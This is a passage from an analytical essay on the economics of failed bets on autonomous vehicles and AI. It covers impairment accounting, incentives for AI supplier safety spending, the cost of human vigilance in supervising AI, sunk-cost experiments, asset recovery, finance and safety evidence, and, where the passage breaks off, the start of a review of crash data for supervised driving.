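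Suppose an asset has a book value of 100 and the firm expects it to earn 15 a year for seven years. The total is 105, so the asset passes the impairment test. But at an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth only about 73 today, so the asset is worth about 27 less to the firm than its book value.

The international rule would record this loss. Under the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), a firm compares the asset's book value with either the sale price minus selling costs or the discounted value of the income from keeping the asset, whichever is larger. That larger amount is close to the definition of fallback value. FASB kept its undiscounted test "for practical reasons". The explanatory text to *IAS 36* rejects such a test because the measure should reflect an investment decision, and any investor would care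 about when the money arrives.

The table gives the loss the firm would record if it kept the asset and if it sold it, at each of two possible sale prices. The figures exclude selling costs and assume there are enough signs of trouble to require an impairment test.

| Sale price | Choice | Loss under the US rule | Loss under the international rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keep | 0 | 27 |
| 10 | Sell | 90 | 90 |
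| 80 | Keep | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | Sell | 20 | 20 |

At a sale price of 10, the firm should keep the asset because it is worth 73 in use. Selling would also mean recording a loss of 90, so a manager who wants to avoid that loss would make the right choice. At a sale price of 80, the firm should sell. Under the international rule, it records a loss of 20 whether it sells or not, so the accounts give managers no reason to prefer either choice. Under the American rule, it records the 20 only if it sells, so a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may keep the asset.

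Under the American test, a small change in a forecast can also cause a large change in reported profit. If the firm expects 14 a year instead of 15, the total is 98 and the asset fails the test. If a buyer would pay the discounted value of that income, about 68, the firm records a loss of 32 instead of none.

Managers make these forecasts themselves. FASB requires them to consider all available evidence and make assumptions that are reasonable in light of the firm's budgets and what it has told others. A chief executive who has told investors that autonomy is close has therefore made an optimistic forecast easier to defend. Managers considering several courses of action must take account of how likely each one is. A one-in-ten chance of a closure that brings in only 10 lowers the expected total from 105 to 95.5, and the asset fails the test. So managers who want to avoid a write-off have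 a reason not to consider closure at all.

The rule also treats unfinished assets more generously than assets in use. A firm must value an asset in use by what it can do now. FASB introduced this requirement because firms could otherwise avoid a write-off by counting income from future improvements. But a firm values an asset still under development by what it expects the finished asset to do. A fleet of taxis waiting for its software might pass the test if the firm's accountants agree that it is still under development, but fail once it carries passengers with drivers. The firm would then have an accounting reason to keep waiting instead of selling a weaker system.

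American firms can't reverse this kind of loss on an asset they keep, even if its prospects improve, whereas the international standard sometimes allows reversals. The American rule therefore gives a manager who thinks autonomy might still arrive next year an extra reason to delay the write-off. The rules leave managers room to delay, but only studies of actual firms can show how often they do.

### When the AI supplier and the user are different firms

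A company that builds a software agent often sells it to another business, which deals with any accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider doesn't bear these losses, but it can charge more for a safer model.

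The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each business, which can add its own safety training before competing for customers. More safety data means fewer accidents, though each addition helps less than the last. The provider's data helps every business but suits each one less well than data that business collects itself.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of what its work is worth to its customers. Suppose the businesses also do safety training, the provider charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain from each deal, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. In Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profits.

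This doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe. If the provider does less, the businesses do more, up to the level of safety they would choose themselves. The product is less safe than it should be only if the provider ought to have gone beyond that level. Competition can even lead the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

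If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fee and everyone invests as before. Adding new liability increases safety work if that work can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the added liability may reduce safety work because it makes the whole business less profitable. A legal minimum level of safety never lowers investment in the model, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

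A travel agency can refuse to pay much for an unsafe model, but a pedestrian can't negotiate with a carmaker. Tsoy's main calculation leaves out harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for. In an extension that includes this harm, more safety work still isn't always better. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and more sales lead to more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

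Tsoy's model covers small errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that the businesses are alike and that AI doesn't drive any of them out of the market. It also has no sunk assets, so nobody in it has to choose between a weaker system and a write-off. The model explains why an AI supplier might do too little safety work, but the explanation applies equally to suppliers that never bet on autonomy.

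### Why supervision can cost more as the AI improves

A firm that sells a weaker system may have to pay people to supervise it. In research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping these people vigilant becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an employer can see only whether the final result is right, and pays the worker a bonus when it is. Checking an item takes effort that the worker values at $1, and it catches every error. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a worker who never checks still has a 90% chance of a bonus. Checking raises that to 100%, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $100.

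Suppose also that each uncaught error costs the employer $5,000.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per item | Expected loss per item if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $5 |

The employer pays for checking with the worst AI but not with the AI that errs one time in a hundred, although $1 of effort would prevent an expected loss of $50. The employer's cost per item therefore rises from $10 to $50, even though the better AI errs a tenth as often. The better AI would be cheaper to use than the worst one only if it erred less than once in 500 items.

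According to the Wharton summary, a company in this position may delay adopting the better AI, use it without supervision and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which can raise what the firm has to pay them.

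An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by planting errors to see whether the worker catches them. If one item in ten contains a planted error, a small bonus is enough again, however good the AI is. This could work for a person who checks documents, but a taxi company can't plant dangerous mistakes in traffic.

The employer can also choose an AI whose failures are easier to predict. The Wharton summary recommends systems that are reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others, because people then know when to pay attention. A weaker system that drives only on certain roads may therefore be cheaper to supervise than one that drives on any road but fails without warning.

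In the failed-product example, much of the 55 for safety work might go to supervision. That cost could rise as the firm's software improves, which would make the safe version less attractive just when full autonomy seems closest.

The owner of a private car gets no bonus for watching the road but has a strong personal reason to avoid a crash. That reason weakens as the software makes fewer mistakes, and it never reflects the full harm of hitting someone else.

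## Experiments on failing projects and on people who supervise machines

When a real company keeps a failing project going, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is escalating its commitment or making a reasonable bet. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same decision and change only how much the company has already spent or who decided to spend it.

### Responsibility for the first decision

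In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to invest money for an imaginary company whose income was falling. Some students first chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, should receive an extra $10 million for development. The others read that someone else had made this choice. All of them then saw the next five years' results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave the chosen line the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

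The company had spent the same $10 million in every version, so the size of the sunk cost can't explain the difference. The result fits the idea that people try to prove their earlier choices right. It doesn't show that the students invested badly, because the task didn't give enough information to work out which line would earn more from the new money, and a line that has done badly may be the one that needs the money most.

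Later researchers have had trouble getting the same result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the task in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to lines that had done well, and who had made the first choice made no difference. The sample size gave the study an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. But Białek and colleagues left out the step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first decision. Writing it may have made the students feel more committed. An executive who has defended a design to the board and to investors is probably more like Staw's students in this respect.

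Other replications are less negative. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined it using experimental economics, in which participants normally earn real money from their decisions. People reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and when the news meant a financial loss. Personal responsibility probably matters in some situations, but its effect looks less dependable than Staw's experiment suggested.

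### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending. They asked American college students whether an airline company should spend $1 million on a plane that radar can't detect, when a rival already sold one that was faster and cheaper to run. In some versions the money would finish a $10 million project that was 90% complete, while in others the company hadn't spent anything yet.

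| Who decides | Project 90% complete | Nothing spent yet |
|---|---|---|
| The student, as company president | 41 of 48 said yes (85%) | 10 of 60 said yes (17%) |
| A company described from outside | 37 of 58 said yes (64%) | 2 of 37 said yes (5%) |

Past spending had a strong effect even on students judging someone else's company. The students may also have had a sensible reason to finish the plane. In the first column, $1 million buys the last tenth of a $10 million plane, while in the second it buys a whole plane that might be much worse. Arkes and Blumer tried to address this by raising the cost of the new plane to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students said yes. But those students would have had to spend ten times as much as those finishing a plane. A better comparison would offer students a nearly finished plane that had cost them nothing.

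In another version, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average answer was 41% when the company had already spent most of the money and 34% when it had spent nothing. A bias of seven percentage points could easily change a decision about autonomy. In the earlier example of paying for one more try, the firm should continue if its chance of success was above about 3.8%, so managers who overestimated a hopeless project's chance by a few points would keep paying for it.

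In the best-known test with real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. There was no significant difference over the last five plays. The early difference is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that discounts increase attendance. Going to a play one has paid for is also quite different from putting more money into a failing project.

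Larger reviews of the evidence support a moderate effect. *Cleaning up the big muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent money or time are more likely to continue. In samples published between 1976 and 2013, the average effect of sunk costs on decisions to continue a project is about 0.44 standard deviations. This means that a random person who has already spent money is keener to continue than a random person who hasn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sunk costs made no difference. However, the results vary a lot, and many experiments don't separate the effect of money spent from other reasons for continuing.

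Some of the variation may come from how researchers measure the sunk-cost effect. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. 23% kept the worse ticket, and about a third of the effect came from people's tendency to value what they already own. But Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in imaginary situations and the opposite effect when they made actual decisions. A questionnaire alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a board will do.

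### What makes people continue or stop

Garland (1990) found that people became steadily more willing to put money into a project as the share of its budget already spent rose. That share is both a sunk cost and a sign of how close the project is to completion, so we can't tell from this finding which one people respond to. The difference matters for autonomy because a company can spend 90% of its budget and still be far from a working system. If executives treat money spent as a measure of progress, they will be most reluctant to stop when they have the least money left to find out whether the product works.

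Experienced people are susceptible too. In an experiment with 285 business people from executive MBA programmes, participants followed a hypothetical new product through three stages and all received the same feedback on its performance. They were generally more willing to continue when they were personally responsible for the product, and when it was highly innovative, as a car without a steering wheel presumably would be. Knowing some economics may not help much either. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, and about a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more. The proportion was the same among students whose economics course had just covered sunk costs. Knowing the particular business may help more, since Garland and colleagues (1990) found no sunk-cost effect when people familiar with oil exploration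 made decisions about oil wells.

Responsibility can also change how people interpret evidence. Schultze (2012) found that people who had started a failing project judged the information they found in a way that favoured investing more, although they didn't look mainly for favourable information. Their judgement of the information explained part of their greater willingness to continue. For a company deciding whether to sell a supervised car, this suggests that giving executives honest test results isn't enough, and that someone who didn't choose the design should also help decide whether the results are good enough.

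Putting a different person in charge is a natural remedy. *Vicarious Entrapment* cites several early experiments in which people escalated less when they weren't responsible for the first decision. Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation and got mixed results. People can also take on someone else's sunk costs. In an experiment by Olivola (2018), which Białek and colleagues describe, people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake because another person had put time, effort and money into it. A new chief executive who admires the old one may likewise be more inclined to continue a taxi programme because of what the old one invested in it.

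A company could also set a budget in advance and stop when the money runs out. Heath (1995) and other researchers on budgeting have found that sunk costs can make people less willing to continue once spending exceeds a budget. But a fixed limit stops good projects as well as bad ones. A budget works better if managers also write down what the system must do by each date, because missing a target is evidence about the project's chance of success.

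Making managers answer for their decisions has less support. *Deescalation strategies*, an influential paper, compares ways to reduce commitment to losing projects. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated its tests of accountability with very similar materials and didn't get the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability, and overall the replication failed. A company shouldn't rely on a review meeting to stop a project it would otherwise continue.

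These findings make it plausible that some managers will put too much into a failed bet on autonomy, but they are only indirect evidence that managers will sell an unsafe product to avoid a write-off. Staw's students had no bonus or career at stake, and their decisions couldn't injure anyone. Unlike the students, a board has advisers, lenders and months in which to decide. A manager might waste shareholders' money on another year of research and still refuse to put a dangerous car on the road. Selling a weaker system can even stop the escalation, if it replaces years of further spending on full autonomy.

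Outside the laboratory, people sometimes do persist when safety is at stake. Sleesman describes a hospital in England, studied by other researchers, that continued unsafe practices and inefficient policies for more than a decade. An organisation full of trained professionals can therefore persist for a long time, though this case can't show how common that is or how much of it comes from sunk costs.

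### Bainbridge's argument about supervision

Even a manager with no attachment to past spending may overestimate how well people can supervise a weaker system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plant operators. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over if something goes wrong.

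Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't maintain close visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The Wharton model of vigilance assumes that employers can get people to check carefully if they pay them enough. If Bainbridge was right, no bonus would be large enough to keep people checking carefully in some jobs.

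The operator may also be unable to tell whether the machine is right. If a company installed a computer because it can consider more information than a person can, and do so faster, nobody can redo its work in time to check it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Taking over from a machine is difficult because skills fade without practice. Someone who hasn't been controlling the process may also need time to understand what is happening, and time is often short in an emergency. Operators are most likely to have to step in when conditions are unusual, so they face the hardest cases with the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A carmaker that sells a supervised system to the public usually can't insist on much training.

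### Drivers who watch the road and still crash

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a car with highly reliable automation for 30 minutes on a test track. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in.

The car's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities didn't prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues attributed them to the drivers' expectations, explaining that the drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act.

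A company may not be able to make a supervised system safe by adding a camera that checks where the driver is looking. The camera can detect that someone is reading a phone, but it can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road expects the car to brake. Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a car that handles more obstacles gives its driver fewer chances to learn that it can't handle all of them.

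Every driver met an obstacle that the researchers chose because it required action, so the 28% isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. Some drivers might also have thought hitting a garbage bag was safer than swerving. To decide whether a supervised car is less safe than the realistic alternatives, we also need to know how often such situations occur, how the same people would cope without automation, and how many other crashes the system prevents. Crash records are better suited to those questions.

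Half an hour is also a short time compared with months of commuting. Drivers may become more bored and more trusting after many uneventful trips, in which case the experiment understates the danger. They may also learn where their own car makes mistakes and watch it more carefully there. We can't learn from a single session which effect is larger.

### People who check an AI system's work

Someone who checks an AI system's written answer usually has more time than a driver. The reviewer can look up a fact or ask a colleague before the answer goes out. Bainbridge's argument still applies when checking the work properly would take as long as doing it. A person who has to approve hundreds of answers an hour can only see whether they look acceptable, and wrong answers from a good language model often do.

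Researchers who want to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch have to include enough mistakes to count. If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 items has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes at all. An experiment therefore needs very long sessions, many participants or an unrealistically high error rate. Raising the error rate is cheapest, but it also reminds participants that the system can't be trusted. The experiment will then probably overestimate how many mistakes a reviewer would catch after a week without seeing any.

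Even an accurate catch rate is not enough to judge how safe the whole arrangement is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software agent answers 10,000 customer requests and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes, so 60 reach customers. The company then buys a better agent that gets only 50 wrong. Its mistakes are harder to notice and the reviewers have become less careful, so they catch just 20%, and 40 reach customers. Customers receive a third fewer mistakes, although the agent makes three-quarters fewer. If the company's staff would have got 100 requests wrong without any AI, both supervised agents are safer than the staff were, even though the reviewers miss most of the better agent's mistakes.

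## Statistical studies of write-offs and safety in firms under financial strain

The records of real firms offer more direct evidence than experiments with students. Economists have studied airlines, workplaces and companies that had bought other companies, though not firms that had bet on AI. Their results still help show what specialised equipment is worth when a plan fails, whether executives stick with failing plans too long, and whether a shortage of money makes firms less safe.

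### What specialised equipment fetches

American companies that reorganise under Chapter 11 bankruptcy must estimate what their assets would fetch if they closed instead. Kermani and Ma (2022), in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, collected estimates from about 400 cases from 2000 to 2018. Specialist appraisers usually make these estimates, assuming the firm sells everything over six months to a year. In the average industry, fixed assets such as buildings, machines and vehicles would fetch 35% of their book value.

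| Industry | Share of fixed assets' book value recovered |
|---|---|
| Local transit | 54% |
| Trucking | 54% |
| Makers of transport equipment | 38% |
| Grocery stores | 36% |
| Wholesalers of durable goods | 33% |
| Business services, including software firms | 31% |

These are averages for whole industries, so they give only a rough idea of what a particular machine would fetch. Ordinary vans and taxis would probably recover close to the 54% for trucking and local transit. A taxi with no steering wheel should recover much less. Kermani and Ma found that recovery is lower for assets that are expensive to move, customised for one user or quick to lose value. The taxi is easy to move, but few other firms could use it and its computers will age fast.

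Warehouse machinery probably varies more. Another company could use a robot on wheels, but conveyors and racks fitted to one building are expensive to move and may not suit the next. Grocers and wholesalers run many warehouses, so a third of book value is a reasonable first guess for a mix of such equipment.

The 31% for business services covers software firms' computers and offices, not their software. For intangible assets, which include software and patents, Kermani and Ma report an average recovery of 25%. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, show that this figure is far too high. Firms usually record their own research as an expense, so most of it never appears on the books. If a firm spends $100 million on research, buys patents for $5 million and could sell the research and patents together for $5 million, it would recover 100% of book value but less than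 5% of what it spent. Once Payne-Mann and Sloan add estimates of this missing spending, the average recovery falls below 3%. In most industries, a dollar of past research, after depreciation, adds about 3.4 cents to what a bankrupt firm expects to recover. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because appraisers may leave out small amounts.

Suppose a firm has spent $1 billion on a robotaxi: $600 million on research, $250 million on factory equipment and $150 million on vehicles. If it recovered 3.4% of what it spent on research, 38% on factory equipment and 54% on vehicles, it would get back about $196 million, ignoring depreciation. If the vehicles had no steering wheels and fetched only 10%, it would get back about $130 million.

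The books include only the $400 million of equipment and vehicles, because the firm has already deducted its research spending from earlier years' profits. Closing would therefore add a loss of about $270 million to the accounts, although the firm would have lost about $870 million in all. A manager's fear of a write-off should be weaker when most of the money went to research than when the firm built a factory or bought another company.

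Selling a failed autonomy programme whole may bring in more than selling it in pieces. For the median bankrupt firm in Kermani and Ma's data, the working business was worth about twice as much as its separate assets. But a failed programme may have no working business to sell, and a rival can hire its engineers without paying the firm anything.

Resale values also depend on how the rest of the industry is doing. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* finds that creditors recover less when other firms in the industry are also struggling, particularly if the assets are of little use elsewhere. Kermani and Ma estimate a modest effect for ordinary ups and downs, with recovery rising by only 1.5 points when an industry's sales grow 10 percentage points faster. If autonomy failed for everyone, the fall in recovery would probably be much larger, and even the 10% in the example might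 be optimistic.

Kermani and Ma rely mostly on appraisals rather than sales, and a firm that wants to reorganise has some reason to make closing look bad. But the estimates were close to auction results where they could compare them. Equipment from aerospace factories fetched about 28% at auction, against 32% in their data.

Their data also bear on whether firms bet too readily on designs that are worth little if the bet fails. When the future is uncertain, firms cut investment more if their equipment would fetch little on resale, and the estimated effect of uncertainty disappears if they could recover the full cost. This matches how a sensible firm behaves in Pindyck's model. Firms generally seem careful with money they can't get back, so one that builds a dedicated design for an uncertain technology is either atypical or unusually confident. Firms also sell off less equipment when it would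 fetch little, which is often sensible even if it can look stubborn.

### Keeping a business because it cost more

To tell stubbornness from good judgement, a researcher needs firms that paid different amounts for similar things by chance. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) finds them among companies that bought other companies with their own shares. In many of these deals, the buyer promises a fixed number of shares, and the deal closes about 105 days later on average. If a buyer promises a million shares at $50 each and a rising stock market lifts them to $54 before closing, the business costs $54 million instead of $50 million, even though the buyer has learned nothing new about it.

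Guenzel matched 279 acquisitions that American buyers had later sold with similar ones that the buyers had kept. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of chance changes in acquisition cost reduced by 8–9% the rate at which buyers sold the business, so where ten sales would have been expected in a year, there would have been about nine. The difference in cost between those percentiles was only slightly more than 1% of the buyer's stock market value.

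A rising market might also make firms keep a business for other reasons, such as better prospects. Guenzel therefore looked at deals that fixed the price in dollars, where a rising market didn't raise the cost. In those deals, market movements before closing didn't predict how soon the buyer sold the business. In deals that fixed the number of shares, movements after closing didn't predict it either, so the higher cost itself is the most likely reason firms kept businesses longer.

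The effect was stronger while the chief executive who had made the purchase remained in charge. Among businesses that buyers eventually sold, the same increase in cost lowered the rate of sale by 13% under that executive and by 7% under a successor. This is better evidence for the role of personal responsibility than Staw's experiment, because these executives made real decisions about businesses with a median price of $99 million. But the effect didn't clearly disappear under the successor, so replacing the person who chose a taxi's design may not be enough to get a fresh decision.

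Guenzel estimates that a chance increase in the cost of buying a business delayed its resale by 87 days on average, with a median of 38. During the delay, the buyers' shares underperformed their industry by 3.9%. That figure may overstate the damage, because a buyer can't set the date of a sale alone and poor results may have prompted the sale. Without detailed cash flow figures for the businesses, Guenzel couldn't measure what the delays cost.

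A three-month delay is short for a programme that has already run for years, but a firm's spending on autonomy can be much more than 1% of its value. Nobody knows whether the effect grows in proportion, so scaling it up to the size of a failed robotaxi programme would be guesswork.

### Late write-offs

Executives can keep a business for many reasons unrelated to accounting. Ramanna and Watts (2009), in *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment*, studied the accounting motive more directly. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify. They looked at firms whose stock market values suggested that their goodwill had lost value, and asked why some hadn't written it down.

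Ramanna and Watts found no evidence that firms avoided write-offs because managers knew of good prospects that investors had missed. They found some evidence that firms avoided write-offs when managers had more to lose from them in pay or reputation. This is a correlation, and researchers cannot observe what managers privately know or why they act. Goodwill is also easier to overvalue than a machine with a second-hand price, although managers' own forecasts matter in the impairment test for machines too.

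Beatty, Liao and Weber (2025) reach a more reassuring result in *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?*. They compared the growth of goodwill with that of other acquired intangible assets and found no evidence of runaway inflation in goodwill between 2010 and 2020. Both findings could be right, since troubled firms may often delay write-offs without adding much to total goodwill across all firms. A company whose product never achieved its promised autonomy is more like the troubled firms.

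Neither study tested whether managers also put a weaker product on sale to avoid a write-off.

### Profits and accidents

Airlines offer some of the best data on whether financial trouble makes a firm's products less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Using the earlier margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits.

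Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer airline accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

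The link seemed strongest in the smaller airlines, while the largest showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of serious injury or damage. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents in the smaller airlines, but higher profits went with more reports in the largest. The extra reports might reflect better reporting rather than more danger, since airlines have some choice about what they report.

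Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch the largest airlines more closely and leave them less freedom to cut safety spending. Those airlines may also find it easier to borrow in a bad year. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show whether the smaller airlines had more accidents because they lacked cash or because they expected to avoid paying part of the damages, as in Shavell's model of firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

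Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. A 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If this is right, the most dangerous time is when managers are close to a target and a small saving could decide whether they reach it.

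Caskey and Ozel similarly found that injury rates were 12% higher in firms that just met or narrowly beat Wall Street's profit forecasts, according to the blog The Pump Handle. Such firms may have given employees more work while spending less on training and maintenance. A promised launch date could put similar pressure on a company working on autonomy. Managers have much more to gain from skipping a test if they might just make the date than if they will clearly miss it.

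### Debt, lenders and bankruptcy

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a firm's debt and when its cash flow suddenly fell, and dropped when cash flow suddenly improved. The injury figures came from a yearly survey by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (Carrier Management, 2016). An earlier version, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared each workplace with itself over time and found that sudden changes in cash flow affected injury rates most in firms with more debt. The cash-flow results are stronger evidence that finances affect safety than the link with debt, because bad management could cause both high debt and many injuries.

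Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. Shareholders therefore seem to bear a good part of the cost of injuries, yet firms still cut safety when money is short. Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes might therefore not be enough, because a company that can't find the cash for safety work this year may skip it even when it expects to pay more later.

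Unlike pedestrians, workers can complain, leave or ask for higher wages if the firm puts them in danger, so a firm might cut safety for outsiders more readily than for its staff. But a crash on a public street attracts much more attention than a back injury in a warehouse, which gives the firm a reason to protect outsiders more.

Recording a loss can also affect safety if it breaches a loan condition. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse when creditors intervene after such a breach, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. A manager who delays a write-off to keep lenders away might therefore be protecting safety spending as well as their own career. The remedy is for the firm to renegotiate the loan or raise new money before recording the loss.

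Bankruptcy may improve service quality at firms in financial distress. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, used lost baggage and late flights to measure quality at American airlines, and allowed for the possibility that poor service causes financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress, but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. Court protection usually lets a firm stop paying many of its old debts for a while, which may leave more money for running the business. Airlines in distress also cut prices to win customers quickly.

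Lost baggage is a poor measure of airline safety, because an airline in financial distress can let baggage handling get worse without an inspector grounding its aircraft. Quality may therefore fall while safety holds. The baggage result is more relevant to a software agent that answers customers, because no inspector checks its answers and a bad one is usually closer in severity to a lost suitcase than to a plane crash.

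### Would a failed autonomy programme behave like these firms?

The studies suggest that the firms most likely to hold on to a failed investment are different from those most likely to cut safety. In Guenzel's data, a chance increase in cost lowered the rate of sale by 13% in firms with plenty of finance but by only 6% in firms without it. Rose found more accidents, and Cohn and Wardlaw more injuries, where money was short. The full argument about weaker systems requires the same firm to hold on to a failed investment and cut safety.

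A start-up whose founder chose the design comes closest. The founder is still in charge, cash is running out, and a supervised product may be all the firm can sell before the next funding round. But it would probably sell the weaker system even without any attachment to past spending, because the alternative is closing. Most of its spending may also have gone on research, which leaves little to write off. The studies of cash and safety fit this firm much better than the studies of sunk costs do.

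A rich parent company can pay for testing and remote operators in a bad year, and it has enough assets to make suing it worthwhile. It can also keep an unsuccessful programme going for a long time, which wastes money but is harmless if the vehicles stay on a test track. The danger returns if the parent sets a deadline for revenue and leaves the unit to find its own savings. However much money the parent has, the unit's managers then have a target to reach, much like the managers in the firms Caskey and Ozel studied.

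The parent company's other businesses also matter. *Entry, exit, and the potential for resource redeployment* argues that firms should leave a disappointing business sooner when they can reuse its people and equipment in related ones, while conglomerates will be slow to leave. General Motors could move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance. A parent with no other car business would have fewer uses for a robotaxi's tooling and designs, so their fallback value would be lower and the parent would have more reason to continue.

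A regulator that can stop operations could prevent financial strain from making a firm less safe, as may have happened with Rose's largest airlines. If a firm loses its permit when it cuts safety, cutting safety no longer saves money. This works only if the regulator can detect the cuts. Aviation inspectors can compare an airline's maintenance with a long-established schedule, but no schedule that old exists for testing driving software or staffing a remote operations centre. A firm short of cash would probably first cut whatever an inspector can't easily count. The regulator also can't rely on the firm's own reports of near misses, since a careful company may report more of them than a careless one.

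If the results for airlines carried over exactly, the effect would be moderate. Rose's main estimate implies that a fleet with 100 crashes in a normal year would have about 108 if its operator's margin fell by 7.6 points. But an airline under strain still flies the same kind of aircraft with the same number of pilots. A firm that gives up on driverless cars and sells a supervised system changes who is responsible for preventing a crash, and that could raise or lower the number of crashes by far more than 8%.

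## Safety records of partly and fully automated systems in use

Safety records from automated cars and warehouses are more direct evidence of how safe a weaker system is than airline accidents are, but their meaning depends on what we compare them with.

A driver deciding whether to switch on a supervised system needs to know whether driving with it is safer than driving without it. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Someone who thinks a firm should have waited instead of selling a supervised car has to compare supervised cars with driverless ones and show that the firm could have built a driverless one. People often use the answer to one of these questions to settle another, for instance by citing the good record of driverless taxis to defend a car that its owner must watch.

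### Supervised cars and ordinary cars

The best evidence on supervised driving comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) covers Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017. Some had a system that steered and controlled speed while the driver watched. Others had only emergency features, such as automatic braking before a collision or a correction when the car drifts out of its lane.

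Cicchino used police reports from 17 states and looked only at crashes that a supervised system might prevent. Each value in the table is the crash rate per mile of cars with the supervised system divided by the rate of similar cars with only the emergency features. A value below 1 means fewer crashes per mile with the supervised system, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

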